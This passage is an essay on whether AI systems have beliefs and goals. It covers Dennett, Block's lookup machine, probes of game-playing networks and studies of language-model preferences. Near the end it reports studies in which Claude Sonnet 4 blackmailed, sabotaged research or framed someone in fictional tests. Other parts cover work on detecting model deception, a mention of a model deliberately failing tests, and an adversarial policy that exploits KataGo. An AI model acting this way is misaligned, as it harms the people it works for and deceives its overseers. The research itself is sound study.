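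MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. Computing MEG requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment, and it may take too much computation in realistic cases. The score also covers only the situations the system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would score about the same. The researchers suggest changing the environment and measuring again, which would combine MEG with the intervention test.

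### What the scores depend on

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective. They imagine a mouse seeking cheese in a maze that has none, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other. They also imagine a mouse seeking a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes.

MEG handles both cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If every policy does equally well, a noisy planner can only guess, so the score is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly reply that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean the goal is absent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses this by reporting both how close a system's policy comes to the best one and how far apart the best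 and worst policies are. When the best and worst policies are close, the system's choices hardly affect how well it does, so they are weak evidence of what it intends.

A low score can also mean that a system is incompetent. A mouse that can't smell may wander even though it wants cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses its abilities, rather than how well it performs.

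Rajcic and Søgaard raise a stronger objection, which is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals can all get the same score until someone changes the maze, and an observer can keep drawing finer distinctions than any set of experiments could test. This limits how precisely anyone can state a goal, but two observers who agree on the maze, the possible actions and the candidate goals will still calculate the same predictive gain.

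Their other serious objection is that MEG treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed rules, although most agents respond to other agents. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, so fixed rules poorly describe a rival that is trying to outguess the system. The computation needed to find the mice's strategies also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

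*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for identifying a goal from behavior alone. Observers would have to see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent would have to choose optimally and carry its goal over perfectly to each new environment. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the study also looks for representations of the goal inside the model. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) had already tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity by training classifiers to recognize whether the network had learned from rare or frequent rewards.

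## Whether anything inside the system has to match

Two systems with the same policy in the same environment get the same maximum entropy goal-directedness score, even if one works out its moves and the other reads them from a list. On Dennett's theory, they also have the same beliefs, because whether a system has beliefs depends only on how well an interpreter can predict it by attributing beliefs to it. Critics think that how the system produces its behavior also matters.

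### Fodor's sentences in the brain

Jerry Fodor set a high standard for what a system must have inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) reports that he held that a theory posits beliefs and desires only if it posits inner states that meet three conditions. The states must have content that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they must have effects; and the generalizations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want, must be largely true of them.

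Dennett called Fodor's position "industrial-strength Realism". He took Fodor to mean that folk psychology detects a pattern dimly, through noise, and that beliefs are real only if the same pattern appears more clearly in the structures of the brain. Dennett's original dot frames fit this description. The program that made them printed perfect bars and then added random dots, so anyone who read the program would find the pattern without the noise.

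Dennett printed a second set of frames to show that order can arise in another way. The black dots clustered around five evenly spaced columns and thinned out gradually on either side, so the bars had no edges. The program then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the color of the majority. This removed many stray dots and produced fairly sharp edges, although the program had no instructions about where an edge should be.

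Dennett and Paul Churchland thought that putting beliefs into words makes them more definite. Dennett also explained why many small processes should add up to something rational. Evolution and learning keep the arrangements that work, so a creature can come to follow a rule of good reasoning without storing a statement of it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

Some readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no effects. He answered with the example of a restaurant window sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passersby affects the crowd more than changing the color of its letters. Dennett thought that a dependence like this shows a cause, whether or not anybody's brain contains a matching sentence.

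The second set of frames shows that Fodor's explanation isn't the only possible one. It doesn't rule out sentences in the brain, and Dennett concluded only that Fodor's view went further than the evidence. The first program nearly always puts the edges of the bars at exactly the tenth dot, the twentieth and so on, while the second often puts them one dot to either side. Dennett thought it could be reasonable to ignore this difference and call both patterns bar code. But someone betting on where the exceptions will fall would do better if they knew which program printed the frame.

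### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that a machine with no intelligence could still behave perfectly sensibly. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's remarks make sense. To keep those remarks consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

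This machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, until someone discovers that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

The stored list is a bit map of everything Aunt Bertha would say. An observer who treats the machine as Aunt Bertha can predict its answers as well as he could predict hers, and with far less work than reading the list. By Dennett's 1991 test, the pattern in the machine's answers is exactly as real as the pattern in hers, because the test depends only on the data. So if having beliefs is just being predictable in this way, the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs for an hour.

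### How long a conversation fits in a table

Block discussed an estimate of the list's size based on psychologist George Miller's calculation that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block noted that the machine could instead store a branching tree with a single reply to each remark. Only the judge's fifty sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but the tree would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

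In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a conversation such a machine could physically support. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and each word carries five bits of information, a low estimate. A minute of talk then carries 1,000 bits, so a table covering one minute needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, entries. Each further second makes the table about 100,000 times larger.

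| Where the table is stored | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A sphere 6.9 billion light-years in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
| The largest store that can send its answers back in time | One bit per Planck volume | 27 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23 seconds |
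| A sphere one mile in radius | A trillion bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

A Planck volume is a cube about 10⁻³⁵ meters across, far smaller than anything that could store a bit in practice. The limit in the second row is lower than in the first because answers can't travel faster than light, which makes most of the larger sphere useless. Even if the universe were ten times older and correspondingly larger, the limit in the first row would rise by only 0.6 seconds.

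### Whether the size answers Block

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold for imaginary machines as well as real ones. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, the whole list might fit inside a head. That might contradict the laws of physics as we know them, but human psychology could stay the same.

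Responding to an early version of the paper in 1978, Dennett proposed an amendment under which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it allows a system to postpone the explosion until the conversation ends, some version of his machine might pass. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, since human thinking may also work only because our problems are short.

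Shieber had defended a similar amendment in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He required that a system's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which he regarded as a precise way of saying that it hasn't memorized its answers. He agreed with Block in principle, but argued that one can tell from the conversation itself whether a system meets this condition, given very weak assumptions about physics. By the figures in the table, anything that talks sensibly for several minutes is not looking up whole conversations.

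The table would have to be so large that, if a real machine converses well, we can infer without opening it that it doesn't work like Block's. But the table's size doesn't tell us what having beliefs consists in. Someone who holds that predictability is enough for having beliefs must either accept that the imaginary machine has them or add a condition that excludes it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

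Ruling out the table still leaves many other possibilities. Some of Searle's critics argued that nobody could explain how a compact program talks so well without supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, found this argument extremely interesting but was reluctant to endorse it, because it makes having a mind depend on how fast the resources a program needs grow with the length of the conversation. Block also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It could run for years without exponential growth in the resources it needs, and he thought that it, like the table, was arguably unintelligent. He said the same of a robot whose computer works from a description of a person's psychological mechanisms, though Shieber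 reports that Block later thought he had overstated the case about the robot.

### Adding a condition on inner workings

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. Pure interpretationism holds that if we can suitably interpret something as having certain beliefs, it has them. Supplemented interpretationism adds that some background condition must also hold. They mention thermometers as a reason for adding such a condition. They classify Dennett's view as supplemented because it requires that attributing beliefs to the system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact.

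Requiring the intentional stance to be the best available way to predict a system excludes a thermometer but not Block's machine. Someone who knows that the machine looks up its answers still can't predict them without the list, so treating it as Aunt Bertha remains the best method available. To exclude the machine, we need a condition on its mechanism, such as Shieber's limit on storage. This is a much weaker requirement than Fodor's because it rules out only one way of producing the behavior.

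Block's position was nearly as permissive. He imagined Martians who act just as people do but whose minds work differently. One species might reason directly in its spoken language, while the other first translates sentences into a logical notation. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that such Martians were intelligent. A theory that requires beliefs to work as they do in human brains risks this mistake.

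Fodor's conditions can also be easy to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe simulated characters in a town called Smallville, each run by a program that stores the character's observations and goals as English sentences. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character went around town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. The sentences have content and affect behavior, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the characters have a language of thought, namely English. But anyone can read those sentences because a programmer set up the program to store them that way, whereas most neural networks contain only numbers, and someone has to find out what the numbers stand for.

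### Reading beliefs from a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a research program whose long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would take the full computational description of an AI and list the AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

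Chalmers wants a log of a system's thoughts to record whole propositions, because we learn too little from single concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log must also distinguish attitudes, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

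Davidson asked how to work out a person's beliefs from behavior, and Chalmers places Dennett in the same tradition. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers notes that getting all these facts is far from practical for a brain but more realistic for a neural network, since researchers can inspect every number in it and rerun it under different conditions.

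Researchers usually decide what a pattern of activity represents by checking what it carries information about and how the rest of the network uses it. Chalmers illustrates both checks with a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Li's team trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activity as input, to tell which color of piece was on each square. They then altered the activity so that the probe's output for a square changed from black to white, and the network's moves suited the altered board.

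The probe alone would have been weaker evidence, because a large enough probe could work out the board itself from traces of the earlier moves, just as a long enough table can match a wall clock's states to the moves of a chess game. Millhouse's rule that complicated interpretations count against a pattern therefore applies to probes too, and simpler probes give stronger evidence. The intervention also shows that the network relies on the information.

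Chalmers acknowledges these methods can't yet produce anything like a full log. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, using cases where they already know whether it is true. That is easy for a board game, where the position is on record, but nobody has a similar record of a system's goals. Chalmers doesn't think a system needs a language of thought to have beliefs and goals, so a successful log wouldn't prove Fodor right. He also expects algorithmic descriptions will often predict a system better than descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals, which he values partly because people can understand them and because they give reasons.

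### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible continuations. The network can also choose moves in a single pass, without the search program. You can predict many of these moves by assuming that the network wants to win and plays well, but you can't tell from this whether it considers future moves or only recognizes good moves by their appearance.

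Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They trained a simple probe to predict the move that Leela should make on its next turn, after the opponent's reply, and the probe was right 92 percent of the time. So the network already contained information about its second move when it chose its first.

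The researchers also ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly different position, then copied the network's activity for one square from the second run into the first. This reduced the network's preference for the correct first move far more when a later move in the solution would land on that square. Some of the network's components carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones, and disabling them made the correct move less likely.

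Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that made look-ahead likely, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. They also didn't identify the exact algorithm or test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Its use of look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

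Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, for which the network favors the winning move partway through its calculation and then drops it. The look-ahead might have failed on these puzzles, or it might have worked and then been overridden. The study repeated Jenner and colleagues' interventions on them and concluded that habits learned in training override the look-ahead. Both kinds of failure produce the same bad move, but someone who knows which one occurred also knows what to repair.

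### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network trained on this game in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network's designers had given it a memory and several rounds of calculation before each move, but no planning program and no model of how the game works.

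The researchers used simple probes to read two things about each square of the warehouse: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Together, these directions formed a map of the route the network would take. The map became more accurate as the network kept calculating, and the network solved more levels if it had extra time before its first move.

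To check that the network was using this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They then altered the activity for a few squares so that the map showed the longer route. The network usually took the longer route, although it would otherwise have chosen the shorter one.

An observer who knows only that the network's goal is to get the boxes onto the marked squares would have predicted the short route and been wrong. In an unaltered level with two equally short routes, that observer could only guess, but someone reading the map could often tell which route the network would take before it moved. In both cases the extra information is about a plan for reaching a goal, so reading the network makes the intentional prediction more precise but doesn't replace it.

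### The Go program that lost to weak players

KataGo is a program for the board game Go, in which players try to surround territory and capture groups of stones by occupying every empty point next to them. KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and won more than 97 percent of its games against the program at superhuman strength.

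Human amateurs could beat the opponent, but it beat KataGo with a trick. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring, and lost the game when the ring was captured. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

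The assumption that KataGo wants to win and plays well had predicted its results against strong human players almost perfectly, but in these games it did worse than guessing. Suppose an observer gives KataGo a 99 percent chance of winning each game, and it then loses 97 out of 100. Recording the results with a code based on that forecast takes about 644 bits, compared with 100 bits for a code that treats each game as a coin toss.

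KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and neither side in those games had learned to set this trap. A mistake about rings therefore rarely lost it a game, and training did little to correct the mistake. This is the weak point in Dennett's explanation of how rational behavior can arise without a matching inner text. If selection produces the rational behavior, we can expect that behavior only in the kinds of situation where selection has acted.

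Testing KataGo on more ordinary games wouldn't have helped. Shieber calculated that if a system answers three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the chance that it can answer fewer than half of all such questions is about one in 500. With 1,000 questions, the chance is about one in 10²⁷. This reasoning holds only if the questions are a random sample of those the system will face, whereas Wang and colleagues' opponent searched for the positions that KataGo handled worst.

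An interpreter could try to keep the intentional description by adding that KataGo believes its ring is safe. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning supports this, since it stayed high until shortly before KataGo lost the stones. Someone who has seen the trick can even use the added belief to predict what KataGo will do the next time. But Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the relevant truths available to it, and everything relevant was on the board, so the rule wouldn't have led anyone to attribute this false belief in advance.

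To predict which shapes cause the mistake, you have to take the design stance and ask how the network judges whether a group will survive. One suggestion is that the network learned to pass information from stone to stone along a group, a method that goes wrong when the stones form a closed loop. This case fits Dennett's ordering of the stances, since someone who knew about the flaw could correct the predictions of someone who knew only that KataGo was superb at Go.

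KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, and the other replaced its usual kind of network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, the usual network design can't be the whole cause.

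### Predicting behavior in unfamiliar situations

Evidence about a system's internals adds little to prediction when people have often seen the system act in similar situations. They can predict that KataGo will beat a human professional without examining how it works inside. Such evidence matters more when two mechanisms fit everything seen so far but would lead to different behavior next. A chess program that looks ahead and one that retrieves stored moves may agree in every position anyone has tried. In a new position, the first can still search for a good move, while the second may have nothing to retrieve. Block's machine has the same limit, since its stored replies cover only an hour of conversation.

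Predicting what a system will do in an unfamiliar position depends on whether it represents that position correctly, as well as on whether it plans. KataGo's designers gave it a search program that looks many moves ahead, but it still lost because the network feeding that search evaluated the ring of stones incorrectly. More search made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

The evidence from Leela and the Sokoban network doesn't yet go that far. Researchers trained the probes on ordinary levels and solvable puzzles, and a probe can fail in strange positions just as the network can. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to search for ways to make it lose, not by examining its network. Langosco and colleagues similarly exposed the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin.

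Combining the two methods would give stronger evidence. Once an attack has found positions KataGo misplays, researchers could train a probe to tell whether the network represents the danger to the ring. If it doesn't, KataGo has a false belief about the board, and correcting its internal activity should make it defend the ring. If the network does represent the danger and KataGo still plays elsewhere, the fault is in how it chooses moves, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles. KataGo would play the lost games the same way in both cases, but a repair for one fault might not fix the other.

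## Beliefs and goals in large language models

Observers know what goal to look for in a network trained only on Go or Sokoban, because it plays only one game. A large language model is trained to predict text, and the same network can draft a contract, argue both sides of a debate and play a pirate. Before asking whether the intentional stance helps us predict a large language model, we have to specify whether we mean the network or a role it plays.

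### Weights, characters and conversations

When we say a language model has beliefs or goals, we could be referring to the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Given any text, the weights assign a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. We could also mean the assistant character that a company trains the network to play, such as Anthropic's Claude, or a single conversation, which is the weights combined with everything written so far.

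Most beliefs are hard to attribute to a model's weights alone, because the same weights can continue an atheist's essay or a bishop's sermon. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, and used the game of twenty questions as an example. The chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions until the player gives up. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its answers, so the conversation had not settled which object it was "thinking of". Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that writes down its object can stick to it as long as it can still read what it wrote.

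Companies deliberately shape the character. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing an "ideal persona" for Claude among the alignment team's jobs. An experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), shows that the same weights can produce different behavior when the model plays a different character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, but significantly more often when it had another name.

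Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AIs from other texts, including science fiction. The weights were the same under every name, so "Claude wouldn't sabotage research" is at best a prediction about the Claude character, and it can fail when the weights produce a different character.

### The case for treating a model as an agent

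Programmers already take the intentional stance toward language models when something goes wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who decides that Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one package-management tool when it uses another. The obvious fix is to name the right tool in the prompt. Nobody could have reached this one-sentence diagnosis by reading the weights. The paper adopts Dennett's view of what it is to have a belief.

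In *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, Angelou (2024) argues that the physical and design stances are little help with language models. Programmers can predict ordinary software by following the code they wrote. But developers train a language model to find its own way of doing a task, and knowing about its layers and graphics cards doesn't help anyone prompt it. Angelou also cites Dennett's remark that Martians smart enough to reach Earth would have beliefs and desires, whatever was inside them.

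A commenter on Angelou's post replied that there is more than one intentional stance. People say that both a thermostat and a friend "want" something, but they expect very different behavior from each. A language model would need its own version, with details that observers have to learn, so calling it an agent does little to predict its behavior. Dennett's starting list of desires for people, such as food and comfort, doesn't help with a language model. Smith and colleagues point out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because we can guess that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

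The design stance is also more useful than Angelou allows. Language models predict each word from the preceding ones, and they sometimes get stuck repeating their own recent output. Knowing this gives a better explanation than conscientiousness when a model measures the same block dozens of times. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned of a parallel between research on scheming AIs and attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals.

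### Beliefs that change with the prompt

To find examples of AI systems lying, Smith and colleagues had to know what the systems believed. In one test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen, and they found it very hard to get it to stop without strong evidence or prompts like those used to bypass safety training. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

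Another test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent whose facility had suffered a security breach. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, it said they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers showed it prompts from the same collection and asked who would write them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

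In both tests the model said something false, but the two interpretations predict different responses to the next message. If told to stop pretending, a model that believes it is Qwen should keep saying so, while one that is playing a part should stop. This ordinary use of the intentional stance works, but it attributes the belief to the model only within one conversation, and a different opening sentence could have produced a different belief.

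Some apparent lies fail this kind of check. In one case, a user asked a multiple-choice question, claimed that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then added an explanation that it was trying to disrupt his plan. An agent that wanted to deceive him would not have included that explanation.

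Smith and colleagues also note that a chatbot's only actions are its words. A person's other behavior can show that they don't believe what they say. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no other behavior to show which statement it believes. Models that use tools or move around an environment provide better evidence of what they believe.

### Building towers from blocks

For *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stack simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

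If one block is 9 centimeters tall and another is 10, measuring each once will put them in the wrong order about 23 percent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to about 1 percent.

The researchers first tested each ability separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do if it used those abilities fully in the larger task, and calculated

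goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

With five blocks, stacking two at random gives 15 centimeters on average, and always stacking the two tallest gives 17.5. A model that could measure perfectly but averaged 16.5 would score 0.6.

Most models scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities, on at least some tasks. The best scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

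An observer who assumed that these models wanted tall towers and knew how to measure would have correctly predicted their general approach but overestimated how carefully they would carry it out. The observer could add a desire to finish quickly, which developers may have trained into the models. Adding this desire helps with prediction because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, so a model's diligence on one task helps predict its diligence on another. But every task involved blocks, and the method assumes that models try harder on the short tests than on the long tasks.

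### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in mazes written out as text. Raghu Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

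The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. It made few bad moves, but three-quarters of them were toward the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who knows this will predict its detours better than one who knows only the goal in its instructions.

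The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the network's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry, but it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from false beliefs about the maze.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong moves an equally inaccurate map would fit by chance. Averaged over grid sizes, the real maze also explained the model's moves better than the reconstruction did (87 percent versus 83 percent). Changing internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change the model's moves, so the evidence that the model uses this map is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network's plans.

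### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required them to answer A or B, swapping the order to cancel any preference for one letter. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ*ₓ* and a spread σ*ₓ*, chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as closely as possible:

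P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Φ converts the gap between two values into a probability. Equal values give 50 percent, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84 percent.

The formula fitted larger models better. The researchers checked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest calculated value more than 60 percent of the time.

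Such a ranking is a real pattern by Dennett's test because it describes the answers in fewer bits than recording each one. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so recording one answer per pair takes 124,750 bits, while a complete ranking takes about 3,800. If a tenth of the answers contradicted the ranking, the ranking and its exceptions together would still take about half as many bits as the full record. But the ranking might reflect something other than desires, such as how pleasant each description sounds.

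Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted values to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equaled one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

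The two results are compatible. Someone with no preference between two identical jars may always take the one at eye level, but will say "either" if asked. GPT-4o may likewise have a consistent way of breaking ties without caring more about one country's people. Alternatively, it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test how it behaves when it has to allocate something such as emergency aid, which neither study did.

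Khan and colleagues found similar effects in five models. They asked 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a second experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly altered the models' preferences on five of the six cultural dimensions. To predict a model's answer to a survey question, an observer may therefore need to know the question's format as well as the model's supposed values.

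### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a model pursues the wrong goal, we might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same problem at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

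The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Problems that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

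Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. This may help explain why Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. The models in that study chose between two short descriptions and answered with one letter, which is closer to an easy question than to a long programming problem.

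A model can have a high score and still be predictable. Suppose a program has to pass one test, and a model writes a passing program with probability *q*. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − *q* and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the error-incoherence, which is the ratio of variance to error, is *q*. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.9, but anyone can predict that it will probably succeed. This doesn't explain the result for longer attempts, since they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

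Inconsistent mistakes can also serve a consistent goal. A model trying to fail a test could choose a different wrong answer each time. The score would show only variance, and anyone relying on it would miss the shared purpose, as Nozick's Martians would. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced models are more likely to fail unpredictably than to consistently pursue one wrong goal. Their results support this for problems with known correct answers, but provide less evidence about goals that a model could achieve in many ways.

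### Whether a trained character carries over

A description of a model's character may fit its behavior in one setting without predicting its behavior in others, as Anthropic discovered with Claude. Until Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training used ordinary chat, and Claude's good behavior in chat was a poor guide to what it would do with tools and a strong goal. In three fictional scenarios testing whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

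Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training, measuring its size in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
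| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most informative because the training and the tests had little in common. The model was trained on examples of advising a person who faced a dilemma, but in the tests it had to act itself. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the misbehavior rate was 19 percent when Claude had not first rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

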